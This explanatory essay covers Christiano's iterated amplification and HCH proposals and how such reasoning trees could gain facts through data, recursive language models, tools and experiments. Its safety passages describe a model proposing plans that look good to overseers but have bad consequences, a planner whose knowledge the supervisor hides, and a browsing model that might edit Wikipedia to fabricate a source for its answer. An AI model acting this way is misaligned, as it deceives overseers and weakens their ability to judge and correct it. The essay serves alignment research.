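# How iterated amplification and HCH could acquire empirical knowledge that no single human holds

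## HCH, iterated amplification and the facts they start without

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do well nor judge reliably, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Ordinary training needs a person or program that can tell good answers from bad ones. When none can, iterated amplification tries to build that judgment from smaller judgments that people can make. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the imaginary arrangement of people that the training aims to imitate. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed both ideas. They work by multiplying one person's thinking, but people gain only part of their knowledge by thinking.

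### The tree

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) starts with a man called Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers each of Hugh's questions as Hugh would if he had that same machine to help him. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and acknowledged that it had many problems.

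Some of the trees that fit this definition are useless. If Hugh and every copy below him pass each question on unaltered, the tree is infinite and nobody does any work. The arrangement becomes useful when Hugh decomposes a question, splitting it into smaller ones whose answers together settle it. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, described how this might work for a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove the conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C, so he sends each one to a separate copy. The copy with lemma A can't prove it either, but could with three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac, and sends those down. The copy who receives Aa sees a proof at once and writes it out.

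That last copy is a leaf, meaning it answers directly and passes nothing further down. The copy working on A receives the proof of Aa, along with a proof, a disproof or a report of no progress for each of Ab and Ac. It then writes up A or sends out more questions. If all goes well, Hugh, at the top, receives A, B and C and combines them, though he has never seen most of the work.

Each person in the tree has only a little time to think. Rafael Harth, another commenter, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes that differ in which human they use and how long each copy gets to think, and that time spent waiting for the copies below must not count toward a person's limit. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied such schemes, describes a version that allows at most n calls to copies in total. HCH is the limiting case with no maximum.

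Even modest settings buy a great deal of thought. With one day per person, ten questions each and ten levels, the tree holds 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, a little over 1.1 billion, and so about three million years of thinking. Asked what such a tree could do, Christiano guessed that it was in the right range to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could send each other pointers to larger bodies of material. He added that most people aren't so optimistic. (Whether understanding can be divided among short-lived reasoners is a dispute of its own.)

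### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody can run a tree like that, so iterated amplification trains a model to approximate it, in rounds. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) write H for the human, X for the current model, and Amplify^H(X) for H and several copies of X working together. Each round starts with amplification. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion Q₁, and X supplies an answer A₁. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H gives a final answer A. In the next step, distillation, X trains on the resulting pairs of Q and A until it can answer questions quickly without the human or subquestions. Copies of the improved X then assist H in the next round. A person would be far too slow to produce all the training data, so a second model learns to predict H's subquestions and final answers.

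*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines iterated amplification more compactly. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M).

At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only the simple questions a person can answer alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search through possible moves improves on a neural network's first guess, the network learns to predict the search's result, and the next search starts from the better guess.

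Iterated amplification approaches HCH because each round adds a level to the tree of people that the model stands in for. A commenter under Cotra's post counted these people, assuming that the untrained model is useless, that H consults two copies of the model each time, and that each round trains the model to imitate this combined system perfectly. After one round the model stands in for one person. After two rounds it stands in for a person with two such assistants, which makes three people, and after n rounds it stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people.

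Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019, first posted in 2016) gives a more formal version of the argument. It starts with a policy ∅ that does nothing. Amplifying ∅ once gives ∅⁺, a computation that calls on nothing useful except H, the person plus whatever tools they have besides the model. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which calls on H and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ calls only on H, one can rewrite ∅⁺⁺ as a longer computation that calls on H alone. The same rewriting works at every later step, and under some simple assumptions the sequence converges to something very similar to HCH. Everything the resulting system can do is therefore some arrangement of calls to that person and those tools. This makes the scheme attractive for safety, but it also means the system cannot acquire a fact that neither the person nor the tools can supply.

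### Salt, sugar and an empty leaf

Christiano illustrates amplification with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The system he starts with, A, can't answer it. A person then gets twenty seconds to do better with A's help. They ask A how to quantify solubility, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. They ask how much of each dissolves in a litre, and A gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person divides the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble, without having contributed any knowledge of chemistry.

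All of this rests on two leaves. A already had both figures and lacked only the step of asking for them and comparing them.

If neither A nor the person has ever seen the figures, the decomposition is as good as before, but the reasoner who gets the salt question has nothing to report. It could split the question again, into how strongly the ions in a salt crystal hold together and how strongly water pulls at them, but chemists have to measure those quantities too, and the copies below don't know them either. Adding copies doesn't help, because they have all read the same books and forgotten the same things. Even averaging their guesses helps less than averaging strangers' guesses would, because copies tend to err in the same direction. Eventually someone has to stir salt into water and measure the result, or read a report by someone who did.

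In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues supplied the facts through a separate channel. They trained models on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human. In one task, the model is given a permutation σ, a rule that shuffles up to 64 items, and has to work out where an item x lands after k shuffles. To apply σ 2k times, the program applies it k times and then k times again. Repeated halving leads to the question of where σ sends x in a single step, which reasoning alone can't answer. The researchers call this a primitive question, and whenever the program asked one, it immediately got the correct answer from a source other than the model being trained. With these lookups, the models learned nearly as fast as they did from ordinary training on the right answers.

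So the experiments are evidence about combining facts, on tasks where the facts were supplied. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its very early stages, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Their sketch of such a task, comparing the two transit designs, gives some sense of how much factual knowledge the leaf questions would require. Within a few levels, it reaches questions about current ridership, the cost of comparable projects, and the interest rate on the debt.

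### What more copies can and cannot supply

An HCH tree may fail to answer a question because it lacks a deduction, an observation, or a lesson spread over more data than one person can absorb. Adding copies of the human fixes the failure only if the tree lacks a deduction.

The original salt and sugar question and the conjecture with its lemmas are both cases of a missing deduction. People in the tree already hold every premise, but nobody has yet put them together. Extra copies can help by adding steps of reasoning, if the problem splits into pieces small enough for one short-lived person.

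When nobody knows the solubility figures, the tree lacks an observation. The line between observation and deduction isn't perfectly sharp. Someone with a thorough grasp of quantum mechanics, the constants of physics and enough patience could in principle deduce how much salt can dissolve in a litre of water. But physicists had to measure those constants in laboratories, so starting from more basic physics changes which observations the tree needs without removing the need for them.

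It is harder to see why HCH would lack lessons spread over a lot of data, because the observations exist and may even be within reach. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, imagines people who have to label photographs of dogs by breed without an identification guide. They can look at labelled photographs, but the link between a dog's appearance and its breed may be too complicated for them to infer from a few examples. A neural network trained on the whole collection can learn this link, which no single photograph contains. If a thousand copies of a labeller each study one photograph for a few minutes, they will report a thousand accurate descriptions, but the copy who receives them will be hardly closer to knowing the link unless somebody already knew which features to ask about. Supporters of HCH reply that the tree needs only the data and a sound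 way to read it, but adding copies doesn't provide either of these.

### How the gap hides behind "more time"

People often picture amplification as giving one person longer to think, which makes it easy to overlook the observations that person lacks. In May 2020, Issa Rice asked on the forum LessWrong how iterated amplification comes to exceed human abilities. Rice wanted to know at what stage the system becomes at least human-level at almost everything, what prevents this at the first stage, and how later stages overcome the obstacle.

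One of the two answers set computing costs aside and treated each round as a doubling of thinking time. The person starts with a day to answer a question and has 2ᵗ days after t rounds. After thirteen rounds, the person has 8,192 days, or about 22 years, which is roughly how long the answerer supposed Rice had been alive. By then the person might hope to match Rice on any question. The answerer gave the example of questions about Wikipedia's culture, where Rice began with an advantage because Rice and the person had different information, but said the person could answer those too with enough time and effort.

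The person would presumably learn Wikipedia's customs by spending some of the 22 years reading Wikipedia. If they spent those years in a room with only pencil and paper, they would learn nothing new about its customs. The example therefore assumes that the person has time to look things up, which a copy in a bare HCH tree doesn't have. The answerer did warn that the idea of a slow reasoner who could answer anything, given unlimited time, was an aid to intuition and not a claim about the method. The other answer used Fermat's Last Theorem as its test, which can't reveal this gap because a proof requires no observations.

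Cotra's summary has a similar gap. One of its conditions for success is that people above some threshold of ability could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given similarly intelligent assistants and unlimited memory and time. The condition doesn't include giving them evidence. The models that anyone would want to supervise this way have much more information about the world than these people do, so the condition wouldn't cover those models if it were read charitably, as a comparison with a system that has no more information than the people have.

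This gap matters for safety because, Barnes argues, a model that knows things its overseers don't may easily be able to suggest plans that look good to them but have seriously bad consequences. Asking the model what it knows has limited use, because people can train it to answer honestly only where they have some way to recognise a good answer. Amplification extends this to questions where people can recognise a good explanation of a good answer, and experiments extend it a little further. Barnes still thinks this is unlikely to cover everything a model might have learnt from unsupervised training, in which it finds patterns in raw data without human labels.

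Christiano had raised a related worry about competition in 2016. He imagined that his brain encodes a random function f of strings of bits. Others can evaluate f only by reading him the bits, one per second, and asking for the result. If the whole amplification procedure lasts N seconds, no copy of him hears more than N bits, so the tree cannot evaluate f on a longer string, however many copies it contains. This doesn't matter if f is noise. If f encodes something about his values, he thought the loss would be tolerable, since an agent can understand "don't do anything terrible" and "leave people in control" without the finer detail. The loss is more serious if f holds information about how to make accurate predictions, because an agent without that information may lose out to one that has it.

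## The view that the tree needs only the data and a sound way to read it

The random function in one person's head illustrates a more ordinary worry, which is that the tree would lose a scientist's trained skill if that skill is just as hard to reach through small pieces of a problem. Replying to critics in 2018, Christiano accepted that this could happen but denied that it counted against the proposal. He said nobody had expected amplification to contain empirical knowledge without contact with the world. He wanted it to converge on a good policy (a rule that maps observations to behaviour) for handling data as it comes in. People would then give that policy whatever data it needs.

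### A policy from data to behaviour

On this view, the facts in a person's memory are convenient but not necessary. A chemist in the tree who had forgotten every solubility figure, but could still read, do arithmetic and tell a careful measurement from a sloppy one, could recover the figures from laboratory reports. In the same way, the tree can discard the facts its members happened to know and relearn them from the source. Christiano extended this to results of pure reasoning that would take the tree too much computation to work out again.

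This makes the critics' task harder. It isn't enough to name something an expert knows and a tree of novices doesn't, because the novices haven't had the expert's data yet. Christiano's test is to imagine that the person had never trained at the task at all, and to ask whether a tree of such people, with access to the data, could still reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour in the limit. A critic needs an example that fails even then, some understanding that short-lived copies can't hold between them however much they read. (Whether there are such examples is a later dispute.)

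The reply also fits the way Christiano had set up capability amplification, in which a policy alternates between receiving an observation and returning an action until its time runs out. One policy can be better than another by handling longer sequences of observations. In the salt and sugar example, the only observation was a question. A system that also receives a thousand laboratory reports can do more than rearrange what one person already knew.

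So the reply answers the objection that HCH has no facts, provided someone has collected the facts and given them to the tree. Letting the copies find facts themselves, such as through live web access, is a separate proposal. Most of the difficulty is then in reading the data. There may be far too much for any one copy to read, and each copy has to decide what to pass up the tree without knowing what the others have seen.

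### Ten thousand patient records

A tree can read more data than any of its members could alone. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of patients who took a certain drug, and nobody in the tree has time to read more than 100. One hypothesis is that the drug cures 60% of patients, and the other is that it cures 50%. The person at the top sends 100 records to each of 100 leaves and asks how many of those patients recovered, then adds up the answers and gets 5,900 cures and 4,100 failures.

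If every patient has the same independent chance p of recovering, the probability of these records is p⁵⁹⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁴¹⁰⁰. To compare the hypotheses, the parent takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

5,900 ln(0.6/0.5) + 4,100 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 1,076 − 915 ≈ 161

A positive number favours 60%, and 161 means that the records are roughly 10⁷⁰ times as probable under a 60% cure rate as under a 50% one. No leaf could have known this, since a leaf with 59 cures has evidence worth only 1.6 on the same scale, or odds of about five to one. If the hospital dealt out the records at random, nearly a quarter of the leaves would have 55 cures or fewer and would lean slightly towards the wrong hypothesis.

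This works because the counts are sufficient statistics. Under either hypothesis, the probability of the records depends only on how many patients recovered, so a leaf that reports its count loses no information relevant to choosing between the hypotheses. If each leaf reported a verdict instead, the parent would receive about 76 votes for 60% and 24 for 50%, and could not calculate the 161 from them.

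It also works because somebody supplied the hypotheses before the counting began. If the leaves had found 5,500 cures, the same sum would come to about −1.4, and a parent who considered only 60% and 50% would report a near tie. A cure rate of 55% fits those counts better than either, by about 50 on the logarithmic scale. The parent could discover this from the same counts, but only if they thought to try another rate.

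The counts don't help with a hypothesis of a different form. Suppose the drug fails when two people in one household take it in the same week, because they keep reinfecting each other. The 10,000 records form almost 50 million pairs, and 99% of those pairs are split between two leaves. Each leaf sees an unremarkable patient who didn't recover and adds one to the failures, so the total is correct but doesn't show the household effect.

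The tree could find the effect easily if anyone suspected it. The leaves would report addresses and dates, another layer would sort them, and the clusters would show up. Christiano's general answer to branches that bear on one another is that a copy can rerun the whole of another branch as part of its own work, since the imagined tree doesn't have to be efficient. That gives every copy access to anything it thinks to ask for. But somebody still has to think of households, or else the tree has to test every possible relation among records, which would also turn up a great many coincidences. (The price of reading everything is a subject of its own.)

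A good decomposition can include a question about such effects. OpenAI gave the example of defending a computer network, which can be split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two kinds of attack might interact. The last question covers a connection that neither of the others would reveal. It's easy to write because there are only two parts and people know that attackers combine both kinds of attack. With 100 leaves there are 4,950 pairs, and the useful question may concern three leaves at once.

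*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) describes this trade-off for language models. It separates three sources of error: connections that run across the pieces, confusion that grows as a model reads more text at once, and mistakes in combining the partial answers. Dividing a text removes much of the confusion but introduces the other two. If confusion grows more than proportionally with length, and the connections across pieces are manageable, a weaker model that reads in pieces can beat a stronger one that reads everything at once. A cure rate doesn't depend on connections across pieces, but the household effect depends almost entirely on them.

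*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) supports the optimists with a proof that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less text in view than an ordinary language model would need. Such recursion is strictly more powerful than working through one long sequence and summarizing along the way. This supports Christiano's claim about the limit, because it means no computation is too big to divide among small workers. However, the theorem covers only problems that someone has already stated precisely, and it doesn't guarantee that anybody in the tree can find the decomposition.

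### Facts looked up one at a time

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues trained a small-scale version of the policy from data to behaviour. Each question came with a context of up to 128 short facts describing, for instance, a permutation or a network of points and arrows. The researchers generated the contexts at random, so memorizing any particular one would not help the model. It had to learn a procedure that would work on whatever facts it received.

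One of the tasks closely resembles the patient records. The context gives a value of −1, 0 or 1 to each string of six binary digits, and the task is to sum the values of all strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0, where a star can be either digit. The hand-written program that stood in for the human expert splits the question into two, one with the first star set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and adds the answers. When no stars are left, it looks up the value. Adding the partial sums gives the exact total, as it did with the counts of cures.

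Across the five tasks, the model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that broke up questions, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls but to show the same advantage, because splitting up a problem is never harder than solving it unaided.

Lookups brought in the facts from outside, and researchers who already knew how to solve the tasks supplied the way of reading them. Hardly any information was lost as answers moved up the tree, because they were exact symbols rather than descriptions. Errors did build up a little, since a question one level deeper depends on several answers from the level below, and accuracy at each new level was slightly lower than the model's accuracy on the pieces. When the answers from below contradicted each other or didn't settle the question,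 the program returned a question mark.

The program handled only small pieces of a context, but it helped train a model that took in all the facts at once and could learn shortcuts that treated the problem as a whole. This is one of the attractions of the method, but it requires the data to fit into the model. A hospital's archive or a long novel wouldn't have fitted into the models of the time.

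### What the summaries leave out

Three years later, Christiano was part of a team that used models to summarize novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary was left, usually three levels above the passages. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, to help it follow the story. The process reduced about 120,000 tokens to at most 384.

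People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so someone could supervise the top of the tree without reading the book. Reading a book took a person over 12 hours on average and writing a summary took another hour, which together is more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

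For the test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for the models to have seen in training, and paid two people to read each one. The best model's summaries earned six points out of seven in a little over 5% of cases and five points in over 15%. On average, they were much worse than the summaries people wrote. Whole-book summaries also scored well below any of the separate steps, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary.

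The losses resemble those in the hospital case. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery, a clue may seem trivial until the last chapter, and by then the leaf's summary has omitted it. A growing resentment between two characters may consist of 50 small remarks, each too slight for any chapter summary. Wu and colleagues suggested that a learned decomposition might help with some of these losses, but doubted that it would help with themes spread so thinly.

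The model did better when its instructions specified what to look for. In a small trial, the researchers put a question about the book into the instructions at every node, asking for an answer or, failing that, a summary of whatever was relevant. They judged that the final text answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, against 10 of 100 when the tree produced ordinary summaries of the same book, divided in the same way. With the question, the model could select relevant details at the leaves, but it had to read the whole book again for each new question.

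The six non-fiction books in the test also did unusually well, placing first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh in the ratings. Wu and colleagues didn't regard this as strong evidence, but it would make sense if a work of history states its main points explicitly while a novel leaves the reader to piece them together. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a tree to read reports rather than fiction.

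The summaries drew on the text of the book and on a good deal that the researchers hadn't supplied, because the model recognised characters from its earlier training. When the team changed many of the names in a *Harry Potter* book, the summary still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although the altered text called him something else. In a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, the model inserted characters who appear only in the original trilogy. On a standard set of questions about books and films, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well as the best existing systems without seeing any summary.

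This complicates the idea of dropping old facts and learning them again. A person might manage to rely only on the records, but a trained model mixes what it remembers with what it has just read, so a correct answer could have come from either. The books from 2020 are therefore better evidence of how well a model reads than the older books are.

### Keeping the original within reach

In the book experiment, each level saw only what the level below had written, so anything a leaf left out could not be recovered. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) removes that restriction by storing the long text as a variable in a programming session. The model is given little more than the text's length and opening, and it writes code to search the text, split it and look at parts of it. The code can also call a language model on any part, thousands of times if needed, and store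 the answers in further variables. The model can reread any passage of the original at any point.

They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. One benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, asked questions whose answers had to be pieced together from a few of 1,000 documents. In another, OOLONG, the model had to work out what sort of thing each entry in a long list was about (a person, a place, a number) and then answer a question about the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs it had to list every pair of users who met some condition, such as both having an entry about a number or a place. The scores, out of 100, were:

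| How GPT-5 handled the text | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it directly | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarized repeatedly | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Used code, with no calls to other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Used code and one layer of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Used code and up to three layers of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

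GPT-5 scored zero on the documents when reading directly because they exceeded its 272,000-token limit. Repeated summarizing, which resembles the method for books, worked fairly well on the documents but failed completely on the pairs, because a summary has to discard something early and almost any entry might belong to a pair. So a tree can find patterns that run across pieces, even when they involve nearly every pair of entries, if the question describes the pattern and the original entries remain available.

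The calls to other models, which resemble HCH, matter most when every line needs some understanding. On OOLONG, code alone tends to fall back on keywords, and adding calls raised the score from 36 to 56. The calls added little when the task was to find a few documents among many, and an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did slightly better there, scoring 94. That agent scored only 4.8 on the pairs. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists GPT-5's scores on 199 OOLONG questions with texts of up to four million tokens as 59% with the whole text as input, 64% as a recursive language model and 72% as a coding agent. Much of the benefit seems to come from handling the text with code, which isn't specific to trees.

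Dividing the work can also do harm. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of the tests with two open models, on OOLONG texts of at most about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the text directly, 60 with one layer of calls and 55 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 went from 0 to 42.1 with one layer, but the zero came from answers in the wrong format, so it is little evidence of how well the model had read. Each score comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the exact size of each change is unreliable. Still, the drop for Kimi K2 is what one would expect if the model could already handle the full length and splitting the text could only add errors.

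Wang also found answers drawn from memory rather than from the text, much as with Voldemort. When asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, DeepSeek with two layers of calls answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, at which atomic nuclei are especially stable, and had nothing to do with the text.

In recursive language models, then, the whole text stays available, but the system misses any part its code never opens. On the large document collections, the models often used prior knowledge to guess which passages were worth a model call. This saves a great deal of reading but will miss a relevant passage that doesn't look relevant. Performance also depended on the first plan for dividing up the task. Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples of decomposition in the instructions greatly improved results on OOLONG, even when the examples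 came from an unrelated task.

### Where the way of reading comes from

If the plan matters this much, the model should ideally learn good plans for itself. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained recursive language models on short texts and tested them on texts 2 to 64 times as long. The skill carried over well, and much better than when they trained the same model to read the text directly. They attribute this to each call still receiving a small, familiar piece, however long the whole text is. Similarly, a plan for counting cures in 1,000 records works unchanged for 10,000.

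Training on the short tasks helped much less with harder tasks that called for a different plan. On eight difficult benchmarks, it raised the average score of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. To improve on this, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 some separate examples from each benchmark and had it work out a program for dividing up that kind of task. They then created artificial tasks that the same program would solve and trained the model on about 8,000 worked solutions. The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5 and used calls in 97% of its attempts, up from 43%.

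The facts in these tests came from the texts, but the method for reading them came from a stronger model that had studied the type of task in advance. Another experiment suggests that an instruction alone does little. Zhang and colleagues combined four tasks that RLM-27B could already solve separately into a series, and it completed the whole series 55% of the time. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy lowered this to 47%. Training on examples of doing so raised it to 78%.

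This doesn't refute Christiano, whose claim concerns the limit and a tree of people who can think of new plans as they go. But it suggests that a sound way to read the data may be as hard to get as the data itself. RLM-27B was still weakest on the tasks closest to the household effect. It improved from 19.1 to 39.8 on CTC-Bench, which includes finding outliers, absences and contradictions in texts of up to a million tokens, and from 13.5 to 15.2 on a part of OBLIQ-Bench that asks for analogous mathematical problems. The questions in these tests also include the kind of pattern to look for, which nobody at the hospital could have told the leaves.

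## The view that the reasoners should have search, tools and experiments

A reasoner at a leaf of the tree who doesn't know the solubility of salt could look it up, or dissolve some and weigh it. Christiano's formal proposal doesn't rule this out. Its H includes whatever tools the person has besides the model, and Christiano doesn't list them, so they could include a browser, a database or a chemistry laboratory. On this view, the tree seems short of facts mainly because people imagine its members without such tools.

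The convergence argument doesn't depend on what H contains, so it still holds when H includes tools. But if H is a careful person with a browser, an arrangement of calls to H depends on whatever the browser displays, including false or hostile pages, and not just on that person's judgement.

### When a tool reaches the outside world

A person with a live browser can give different answers to the same question at different times, unlike a calculator or, for the most part, a person with a printed encyclopedia. For example, Monday's correct answer about the interest a city pays on new debt may be wrong by Thursday. H is then no longer a fixed rule from questions to answers, so the target keeps changing for a training process that should settle towards HCH. Counting the date and the whole state of the web as part of the question would restore the fixed rule, but nobody can give a model the whole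 state of the web to train on.

Two copies may also see different pages while working on the same problem. Suppose the city is comparing a transit design that costs $2 billion with one that costs $2.05 billion, and would repay either over 30 years. One copy prices the cheaper design using a page that gives an interest rate of 4.5%, and reports repayments of about $123 million a year. The other prices the more expensive design using a more recent page that gives a rate of 4%, and reports about $119 million. Both calculate correctly, but their parent concludes that the more expensive design would be easier to pay for, which is false at any interest rate. The parent could have prevented the mistake by looking up the rate once and putting it in both questions, but only after realising that both answers depended on it.

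Actions are even harder to fit into the tree. Christiano proposed handling branches that bear on one another by letting a copy rerun a whole branch. This is harmless if the branch contains only thought, but if it includes emailing a hospital for its records, a hundred copies rerunning it would send a hundred emails. A sensible design would make each outside call once, record the result with its date, and let every copy read the record. The copies would then share a memory, which they don't have in HCH as Christiano defined it.

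Even a search can leave public traces. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses a problem that Anthropic, the AI company, found when testing agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly to carry out a task. Some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into permanent pages that search engines can index. Over many test runs, fragments of the agents' searches ended up in public web addresses, where later agents could find them. The post compares this to ants that coordinate by leaving scent trails. One copy's search could likewise change what another copy finds, without either intending it.

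### An archive, a search engine and a laboratory

A frozen archive avoids most of these problems. Every copy sees the same documents and can repeat any search without changing what the others find, and an auditor can later check what a copy saw. BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark on which GPT-5 searched through documents, uses a fixed collection instead of the open web. But an archive contains only what the people who assembled it chose to keep, and nothing from after that date.

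Live search can supply this month's ridership and today's interest rate, but it returns only what somebody has observed, written down and put online. If nobody has studied how many drivers in the city would switch to a tram, the copies may well find a confident guess, but they won't find the actual number.

The tree would have to commission an experiment to get facts of that kind. In the hospital example, a copy might suspect that the drug fails when two people in a household take it in the same week. The records can show that such patients recover less often, but the cause may be that people who fall ill together have caught a worse infection. A trial could separate the two explanations by assigning some couples to take the drug together and others to take it a few weeks apart.

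The formal proposal allows for experiments. A copy could run a quick test itself, since H's tools can include a laboratory. A slow trial fits better as an action of the whole system. In Christiano's setup, the next observation arrives as soon as the policy has acted, so the six months patients take to recover wouldn't count against a one-day time limit. But the copies who ordered the trial would be gone by the time the results arrived, so they would have to leave notes explaining what it was meant to test.

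Of these sources, only an experiment can answer a question that nobody has investigated. A bad decision can also do the most harm in an experiment, and someone has to make that decision before the results are known.

### What the trained model stores

The training data determine what survives distillation. Suppose a person looks up yesterday's ridership and finds 412,000. If the data contain only the question and the final answer, the model learns a figure that is already going out of date. If the question comes up on many days with different answers, the model does best by producing a number that is plausible for the time of year, so it learns to state guesses as confidently as someone who looked them up.

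The training data could instead include the person's steps, such as the query they typed, the link they opened and the figure they copied. The model would then learn how to look things up, a skill that ages much more slowly than the figure. But it would need a browser of its own. A model that imitates a person at a browser without having one can only make up the page that the person would have seen. (The machine in the definition of HCH imitates Hugh perfectly, so if Hugh has a browser, the machine must somehow know the contents of every page he might open.)

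The facts in the 2018 experiments were random, so the model had no reason to memorize them. With real facts, it is less obvious what to memorize. The solubility of salt is worth memorizing and today's interest rate isn't, but the cost of comparable transit projects falls somewhere in between. It changes slowly enough that a model might reasonably memorize it, and fast enough that the old figure could mislead someone a few years later. An old figure can also persist through several rounds of training, because the person in the next round may accept it from the model without checking, and their answer then becomes training data for the round after that. If every answer came with a source and a date, a later copy of the model could at least tell when to look the figure up again.

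### Who judges a risky consultation

Christiano discussed tools of this kind in December 2022, in a written conversation with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. They considered a simpler arrangement than HCH. One model, the planner, proposes and carries out actions. Another, the supervisor, answers a person's questions about what a plan would do, such as how turning on a machine would affect the temperature in a room. The person uses the answers to decide the planner's reward. Christiano was happy to treat the supervisor as another output of the same neural network, so that training would shape the network's internal workings for both jobs.

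Alfour doubted that the supervisor could keep up with the planner. A planner might read about teaching methods online, try nine that fail and then a tenth that works. He couldn't see how a supervisor that only answers questions would learn the same techniques. Christiano replied that the supervisor learns from all the same data, including the results of the planner's every search and experiment. The planner learns to use the data to propose plans that will earn a high reward, and the supervisor learns to use it to answer questions about the effects of those plans.

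They used a calculator as their example of an outside tool. The planner chooses whether and how to consult it, and the supervisor helps the person judge that choice before anyone has seen the result. Both models then see it and can change their beliefs. Christiano usually assumed that rewards would depend on how good a step looked in advance, not on how it turned out. Under that rule, a planner would probably get a low reward for a consultation that was useful for killing everyone and did little to help people understand plans.

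This seems workable for web searches, because a person can usually tell whether a query is reasonable without knowing what it will return. It is harder for experiments, because whether a trial is safe can depend on the fact it is meant to discover, and the supervisor can't get that fact from the existing data, even with access to all of it.

Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs, though he didn't expect either model to foresee consequences perfectly. He thought training could achieve this because the supervisor can always report those beliefs, so training should favor a different answer only if it scores better. His own research was about cases where this goes wrong because the planner implicitly understands a consequence of its plan but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding to answer questions. This can happen even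 when both models have read the same page.

Alfour also worried that as a planner relies more on notes, tools and other systems, the combined system may come to do the important thinking, and the planner's own beliefs will explain less of what happens. Christiano accepted that a model with something as simple as pencil and paper can think in ways that the model alone can't. But he thought that if people can't align the planner because the planner can't align whatever it becomes part of, someone still has to explain why that later task is so hard. They ran out of time before settling the disagreement. It applies directly to a tree with a browser and shared records, in which no single reasoner ever holds the whole plan.

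### From one browser to teams of agents

In 2021, OpenAI built WebGPT, which was something like a single person with a browser. It was a version of GPT-3 that could search Bing, follow links, search within a page and save quotations in a text-based browser. People first answered questions in the same browser, and the model learned to imitate their steps. Then people compared pairs of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained another model to predict which they would prefer and used it to choose the best of several attempts. Because the answers came with quotations, the judges could check them without doing the research themselves. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

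WebGPT learned to look things up, as H with a browser would, but it had no copies to consult. Its developers wrote that a model with a less restricted browser, one that could fill in forms, might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, so it would probably encourage this even if no human demonstrator had done it. The developers thought the risk was very low for WebGPT, which could do little more than search and click. Christiano's rule of judging steps in advance would help here, since the edit would look bad before it had any effect.

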